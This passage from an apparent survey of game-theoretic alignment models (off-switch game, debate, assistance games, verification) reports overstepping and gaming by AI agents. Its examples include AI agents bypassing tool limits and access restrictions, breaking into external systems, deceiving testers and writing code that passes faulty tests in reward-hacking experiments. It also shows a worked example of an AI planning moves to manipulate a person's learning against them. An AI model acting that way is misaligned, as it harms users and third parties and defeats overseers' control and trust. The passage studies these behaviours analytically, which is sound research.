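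All of these checkers also need a definition of what they are checking for. Alfonseca and colleagues assume an explicit harmful action, and Melo and colleagues assume that someone has already written the judge. But a rule written in advance can't refer to a fact that nobody knows yet. Großmann gives the example of an AI system that helps a drug company make two proteins bind more tightly, which may be harmless today but could be dangerous if a new pathogen turns out to rely on a similar bond.

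Even a narrow rule, such as removing gender bias from the way a program represents words, requires contested choices. Großmann describes a method that breaks the link between "receptionist" and "female" but keeps the one between "queen" and "female", so someone had to decide which links are stereotypes and which belong to a word's meaning. A checker could prove that the program follows that person's list, but people could still disagree about whether the list is right.

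## What the models share, where they differ and what they leave out of real systems

The eight models give the person and the AI very different jobs.

| Model | The person | The AI | What both know | Result | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Assistance game** | Knows what they want and plays their half of the plan | Shares the person's payoff but has to infer it | The state, the prior and each other's policy | A jointly optimal pair of policies | That of a POMDP, or NEXP-hard if both have private observations |
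| **Learning in assistance games** | Follows a prescribed learning algorithm | Shares the payoff and learns from rewards | The person's action and the reward in each round | At least 63% of the best joint payoff in the long run | Feasible, but a better guarantee would imply RP = NP |
| **Off-switch game** | Knows what the action is worth and judges correctly | Shares the payoff but is unsure of it | The options and how the person decides | Deferring is optimal | A comparison of a few averages |
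| **Debate** | Judges one step or sub-claim correctly | Two systems with opposed payoffs | The question and the rules | Honesty wins, as a dominant strategy or in an equilibrium | Small for the judge, polynomial to unlimited for the debaters |
| **Agreement protocols** | Reasons perfectly from the evidence | Does the same | What each could have observed, and sometimes a prior | Approximate agreement within a limited number of messages | Ignored for ideal agents, enormous for limited ones |
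| **Human–machine contest** | Has read the machine's strategy and plays a best response | Pursues its own payoff | The rules of the game | Four assumptions conflict, though the preprint's proof has a gap | Possibly as much as the machine itself uses |
| **AIXI** | Is part of the environment | Maximises expected reward over all programs | Nothing in particular | Optimal under its own prior | Not computable |
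| **Checking alignment** | Defines harm and takes no other part | Can be any program | The checker has the full code and input | No checker is right about every program | Undecidable in general, NP-hard for networks without loops |

### Shared payoffs, opposed payoffs and the cases between

In the assistance and off-switch games, the person and the assistant both receive the person's payoff. If the assistant bypasses the person, it does so because it expects the person to gain, so the remedies are better information and better communication. Debate instead protects the judge by rewarding a second AI system for exposing the first, and it would fail if the two systems had a common interest in misleading the judge.

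Azaria argues in *Irrational, but Adaptive and Goal Oriented* that it is nearly impossible to find a real interaction in which the participants' goals are identical or exactly opposed. A shop's chatbot helps customers but also tries to sell them something. A navigation app may send a driver along a particular road to collect data about it. Even two people playing chess usually both want to enjoy the game.

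A small conflict of interest does not always overturn a theorem's conclusion. In the off-switch example, an action is worth +10 with probability 0.8 and −20 otherwise. Suppose the assistant also earns a commission of k whenever the action goes ahead. Acting at once is then worth 4 + k to the assistant, while waiting for a rational person to decide is worth 0.8 × (10 + k). Waiting is better as long as k is below 20, because a bad action is then still a net loss for the assistant. If the person errs 10% of the time, the limit drops to about 10.8. The larger the commission, the less human error it takes to make acting at once the better choice for the assistant.

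The theorems also differ in whether they are about a policy or about a checker. The off-switch theorem describes what an assistant does if it maximises a certain payoff, but it doesn't show whether a particular neural network is such an assistant. The undecidability theorems are about checking, and they apply to any program, whether or not it has goals. A developer who wanted to rely on the off-switch theorem would need to check at least one real system, which Rice's theorem does not rule out. Debate involves both a policy and a checker, since it uses the policies of two AI systems to check an answer, but it does not check the systems themselves.

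### An AI that maximises a given payoff

Most of the policy theorems are about which policy maximises a given payoff. Developers of language models instead obtain a policy through training, which adjusts a network until its outputs score well. The resulting policy contains no explicit payoff function.

Immorlica and colleagues accept this but argue that a payoff is still a reasonable description, because training leads a model to act as though it were maximising some implicit preferences. They distinguish these from the preferences a user adds in a prompt. The user cannot directly control the preferences from training, which can affect how far the model follows the prompt.

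How well this description fits is an empirical matter, and several reports from 2026 bear on it. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) describes four kinds of behaviour by its Claude models:

- exploiting a basic software flaw to run commands on a server;
- submitting a sensitive form on a real website;
- working around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee;
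- using link-shortening services to get around the limits of a tool for fetching web pages.

Anthropic judged that the cases it had found had minimal impact. The month before, OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. CNA's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026) cites a Wall Street Journal report that researchers had raised concerns during internal testing. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reports that, according to OpenAI's head of safety systems, the model showed high levels of deception and was willing to go beyond what it had been asked to do without checking back for directions.

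The models may still have been maximising something. An assistant that doesn't check back might be pursuing the user's payoff but be too sure that it knows what that is, or it might be pursuing something else, such as a high score. The off-switch game predicts the same behaviour in both cases. Fortune (2026) reports some evidence for the second explanation. Redwood Research, an outside group that OpenAI brought in after its agents breached the AI company Hugging Face, described the agents' behaviour as score-seeking rather than a longer-term scheme. OpenAI and Anthropic have both identified their reinforcement learning environments as a source of the problem. A model that learned to seek scores would still fit a theorem about maximising, but its payoff would differ from the one the theorist assumed.

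An agent whose behaviour changes with the agents around it is harder to describe with any fixed payoff. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with about 20,000 agents. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that correct code could not pass. It could submit honest code, report the fault, or cheat, against its instructions, by writing code that passed the faulty test. Working alone, agents using one OpenAI model cheated 7% of the time. In teams, agents could read a record of their teammates' submissions. Of those who saw a cheat labelled "accepted" in the record, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those who saw only honest work. The agents' weights, the numbers set during training, were the same throughout.

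This is consistent with the definition of a policy, which can depend on everything a player has observed. It is harder to reconcile with an agent that knows its payoff, because a teammate's code doesn't change the task or the rule against cheating.

A defender of the payoff model could reply that the agents were unsure what their developers wanted and treated the label as evidence, much as an assistant does in an assistance game. Some results support this. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated. Among agents who worked in a team with an empty record and were not told this, 4 of 68 cheated. Copying fell from 96% to 68% when Vaid added a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a teammate's cheat.

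But 68% is a lot for agents that had both the original rule and the audit to go by. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents who saw them in the record cheated anyway. Vaid suggests the record also shows agents how to cheat, because it contains working code that passes a test no honest solution can pass. That would explain why agents copied rejected cheats, though an agent that cared only about acceptance would have little reason to do so. A theorist could always define a more complicated payoff that fits all these results, but that payoff would predict very little about the next experiment.

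The results also vary between models. Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. The percentages may not apply to other work, because Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments and every task was a programming problem with one faulty test.

Some theorems depend much more than others on the assumption that the agent maximises something. The off-switch theorem requires an assistant that maximises the person's payoff given correct beliefs, and AIXI is defined by what it maximises. Carey and Everitt's guarantee requires only that the assistant obeys, for whatever reason. A filter that replaces unacceptable outputs works regardless of why the network produced them, as long as the judge inside the filter correctly identifies which outputs are unacceptable.

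### A person with fixed preferences and simple errors

The person in an assistance game has one fixed θ, and the noisily rational human errs according to a fixed formula. Azaria lists many ways in which people differ from these models. They may not know their own preferences, and their choices depend on the wording of the options, their emotions and the complexity of the task.

People also change their behaviour once they know what an AI system does. Azaria's example is a self-driving car that stops in the middle of a highway whenever it predicts that a pedestrian wants to cross. The prediction may be accurate for the people in the training data, but once pedestrians learn that the car will stop, more of them will cross. Children may step forward just to make it brake. A best response to how people behaved before the car existed may therefore work poorly once they adapt to it.

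In *Effect of Adaptation Rate and Cost Display in a Human-AI Interaction Game*, Isa, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested whether the speed of an AI's learning affects what people do. Participants moved a cursor for 25 seconds at a time, trying to keep a circle on the screen as small as possible. The circle's size showed their cost, which depended on the cursor's position and on numbers that an AI was adjusting. The AI kept changing those numbers in whichever direction lowered its own, different cost. Isa and colleagues varied how quickly it did so from trial to trial.

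The payoffs were the same however fast the AI adapted. People ended up near the Nash equilibrium when it adapted slowly, but when it adapted quickly they ended up near the Stackelberg equilibrium with the person as leader, which was better for them.

The earlier two-action game shows how this can happen. Suppose both players are choosing B and earning 6. If the assistant reacts slowly, a person who briefly tries A gets 0 and goes back to B. If the assistant follows almost at once, the person gets 10 and stays with A. People can thus lead an AI without knowing it. Isa and colleagues reproduced the pattern with a simulated person who tries a small movement in each of two opposite directions, waits for the AI to respond, and then moves towards the lower cost. A simulated person who considered only their own costs and treated the AI's numbers as fixed would have ended up in the same place whatever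 the AI's speed.

The AI's cost was lowest at an intermediate speed, while people did best when the AI was fast. A developer who tuned the speed to minimize the AI's cost would therefore not have chosen the best speed for users.

The display also affected participants' choices. Another group saw a grid of shaded dots that showed what their cost would be at nearby positions if the AI stayed still. Their choices moved towards the Nash equilibrium even though neither player's payoff had changed, probably because the display encouraged them to ignore the AI's reaction. The tasks were short, with 30 people in each version, and participants could see their cost, whereas users of a real assistant often can't tell how well they are doing until much later.

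An AI that knows how a person learns can also steer them deliberately. In one common type of learning model, the person scores each action by the payoffs it brought, or would have brought, in the past, and usually picks the action with the highest score. An AI that knows this rule can treat the scores as the state of a Markov decision process and plan its own moves to change them.

Suppose a person and an AI repeatedly compete for a delivery slot. If one claims it and the other gives way, the one who claims it gets 5 and the other gets 1. If both give way, they get 3 each, and if both claim it, they get nothing. The person always makes the choice that would have earned more over the last ten rounds. Because the AI has always given way so far, the person claims the slot every time.

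An AI that only responds to this behaviour will keep giving way, because giving way earns it 1 and claiming the slot earns it 0. An AI that plans ahead claims the slot for seven rounds, in which both get nothing. By then, giving way would have earned the person an average of 1.6 per round over the last ten rounds, compared with 1.5 for claiming, so the person starts giving way. Over 100 rounds, planning raises the AI's total from 100 to 465 and lowers the person's from 500 to 93.

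The same technique can help the person when the AI shares their goal. If both players in the two-action game have been choosing B, an assistant can switch to A for four rounds, at a loss of 24 points. After that, A has the better record, so the person switches too, and both earn 10 per round instead of 6. Whether the technique helps or harms the person depends only on the AI's payoff. The assistance theorems avoid harmful manipulation by assuming that the payoff is shared, and they offer no protection if it isn't.

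As a partial remedy, Azaria proposes that developers fit a model of human behaviour, find the best AI for it, see how people respond to that AI, and then fit the model again. Azaria also suggests having the AI maximise a weighted average of its own payoff and the person's. Azaria expects this to help even a selfish AI, because models of people are inaccurate and people tend to depart from them in ways that benefit themselves. Giving some weight to the person's payoff partly allows for these departures. Neither method comes with a guarantee like those for assistance games.

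### Rules and priors that everyone knows

If the rules of a game are common knowledge, no player is wrong about them or suspects another player of being wrong. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which this condition failed seriously. During cybersecurity tests, Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' systems. The models had been told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected them to the open internet, so attacks that were legitimate in the game described to them were real break-ins.

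Fortune reports that Anthropic found a pattern of "motivated reasoning" in its Mythos 5 model, which kept believing it was in a simulation even after it found evidence that it was online. An ideal reasoner could do the same if it had the wrong prior. A player who is certain of the stated rules can never learn that they are false, because Bayes' rule leaves a probability of 1 unchanged. A player who starts out 99.9% sure of them would still be about 95% sure after seeing one piece of evidence that is 50 times more likely on the real internet than in a simulation. A second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would lower this to about 29%.

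Theorists can model an assistant's doubts about the rules by adding them to the hidden state of a POMDP. The assistant would then have a reason to check whether it is in a simulation before doing something that would be harmful outside one. But each yes-or-no doubt can double the number of hidden states, so 20 doubts can multiply it by about a million. The theorist also has to think of each doubt in advance, so the prior would not include a configuration error that nobody had imagined.

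Priors about people raise the same difficulty. To learn from a person's action, an assistant in a CIRL game has to know what the person would have done for other values of θ. But someone talking to a chatbot may never have considered what different wording would have implied.

Some theorems assume less common knowledge but have other requirements. For example, conversation calibration requires a long series of cases with known outcomes, and the sampling version of debate requires an agreed rule for combining sub-claims.

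### One person, one assistant and a short list of actions

Real assistants have many users, who affect one another. Immorlica and colleagues allow for this by giving each player in a game their own AI. They point out that an AI can leave people worse off even if it only lowers the cost of an action.

For example, suppose two people apply for a job worth 10 to each of them. A polished application beats an unpolished one, and if the two are equally good, each person has an even chance. If polishing takes time and effort worth 6, neither person does it, because a certain win would be worth only 4 after polishing, while an even chance without polishing is worth 5. Now suppose each person gets an AI assistant that reduces the time and effort to 2. Polishing becomes worthwhile whatever the other applicant does, so both polish and each expects 3 instead of 5. Each assistant has served its user perfectly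 and would count as a success in a model with one person and one assistant.

AI systems can also affect one another. If each agent in a team of 16 independently cheats 7% of the time, there is about a 69% chance that at least one will cheat in the first round. If the system accepts that cheat and the others respond at the rates that Vaid found in teams, about 66% of the team will cheat in the second round, even though a developer who tested the agents one at a time would have measured 7%.

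The calculation is rough because the rate at which a first cheat appears depends heavily on the instructions. Vaid found almost no cheating in large teams that started with an empty record and had no information about what would be accepted. In networks of 256 agents where each could see the work of six neighbours, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of those without one. On average, 30% of agents were cheating three rounds after the first full round of exposure. The share was only 12% when honest agents posted warnings about the faulty test. None of the 3,055 agents cheated when the networks moved on to a second problem. Whether cheating lasts may therefore depend on what agents carry over from one task to the next, which a game with a single assistant and a single task leaves out.

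A formal game also lists every action in advance. In the off-switch game, "act" stands for every way of bypassing the person. The proof doesn't depend on which way the assistant uses, but an engineer trying to prevent a bypass has to know the specific ways it could happen. Claude's use of link shorteners shows why this is difficult. The designers had limited what the fetching tool could do, and the model combined permitted steps to get past the limit.

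When actions consist of text, the number of possible actions is also enormous. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10^400 strings of 100 words. Most are nonsense, but even the sensible ones are too many for an algorithm whose running time grows with the number of actions. AssistanceZero handled about 20,000 actions by learning which ones were promising, but as a result it has no proof of optimality.

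Immorlica and colleagues assume that the AI only sends messages and that the user takes, or can veto, every action that affects the payoffs. They expect that models may have to give AI systems more power as people delegate more to those systems. A user can't veto a form that an agent submits before the user has seen it. The owner of the website that receives the form isn't a player in most of these games, so a policy could be jointly optimal for the person and the assistant while harming someone whose payoff the model doesn't include.

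### Why guarantees and impossibilities travel differently

When an assumption is false, the consequences depend on the kind of theorem. Some theorems guarantee that a policy does well in every situation of a certain type. If a real situation is not of that type, the guarantee no longer applies, but the policy may still do well. For example, deferring to a person who sometimes errs can still be optimal, but finding out whether it is requires a separate calculation.

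An impossibility theorem about computation shows that no method does well in every situation of a certain type. It applies to real systems only if they face the hard situations of that type, because a method that fails on some inputs may still work on all the inputs that anyone cares about.

Making a model more realistic can therefore strengthen its impossibility results and weaken its guarantees. If a theorist adds new situations and keeps all the old ones, an impossibility still holds because the hard cases are still there, but a guarantee may fail in the new situations. In learning, for example, the 63% ceiling still applies if preferences can react to earlier play, but the matching guarantee does not.

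If the theorist instead narrows a model to fewer situations, its guarantees still hold, but its impossibility results may not. For example, undecidability disappears when programs have limited memory and inputs have a fixed length, and the 63% ceiling disappears in action-separable games.

How often hard cases come up depends on how they are chosen. If one request in a billion defeats a checker, a million random requests have about a 0.1% chance of including such a request, but an opponent will search for one. The opponent in matching pennies is defined by the predictor's mistakes, and a dishonest debater picks the argument whose flaw is hardest to find. Training can have a similar effect without an opponent because it rewards any output that passes the check, even one that passes only because the check is wrong. A worst-case theorem is therefore more relevant to a checker that developers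 also use as a training signal than to one they use only to inspect finished systems.

Some impossibility theorems don't depend on hard cases. Ismail's theorem, for example, stops applying if one of its assumptions about the person is false, just as a guarantee would.

### The case for simple models

Azaria cites the economist Ariel Rubinstein's view that game theory has very limited use in practice, and adds that many scholars think it usually fails to solve real-life problems. Azaria still wants AI systems to reason about people's goals, and compares predicting people's actions without considering those goals to predicting the words of an answer without considering the question.

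Modellers can reply that a simple model lets them change one thing at a time. In the shopping example of Immorlica and colleagues, the user is rational and everything the AI tells them is accurate, so the AI's payoff must be the reason the user gains nothing. This would be hard to establish by studying a real chatbot, which also makes factual errors and talks to users who misread it. Immorlica and colleagues add that treating AI as an agent doesn't exclude the older view of it as a tool, since a tool is an agent with trivial preferences.

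The File Deletion Game shows that private information is enough to undermine deference to oversight. In Carey's example, a single sign error in the reward function is enough. Fixing one of these problems would give an engineer no reason to expect the other to go away.

Experimenters simplify for the same reason. Vaid used problems with one faulty test, planted the first cheater and showed different agents identical code with different labels. No real software team works like this, but the design let Vaid attribute the difference in copying to the label.

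Simple models can also predict how real people behave. The participants in the cursor experiment weren't told the AI's payoff or how it learned, and nothing suggests that they calculated an equilibrium. Game theory still predicted the two places where they would end up, and which one a slow or a fast AI would lead to. The prediction was incomplete because the display also had an effect, which a model that contains only payoffs can't account for.

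This defence works better for the direction of an effect than for its size. In the off-switch example, the assistant should defer if the person errs less than a third of the time, but that figure comes entirely from the invented payoffs of +10 and −20. If the bad outcome were −200, the limit would be one-sixth. Above that limit, the assistant should switch itself off instead of acting, because acting would now have an expected payoff of −32. To use the result, a developer would have to estimate how much harm the real action could do and how often real users make the wrong decision about it.
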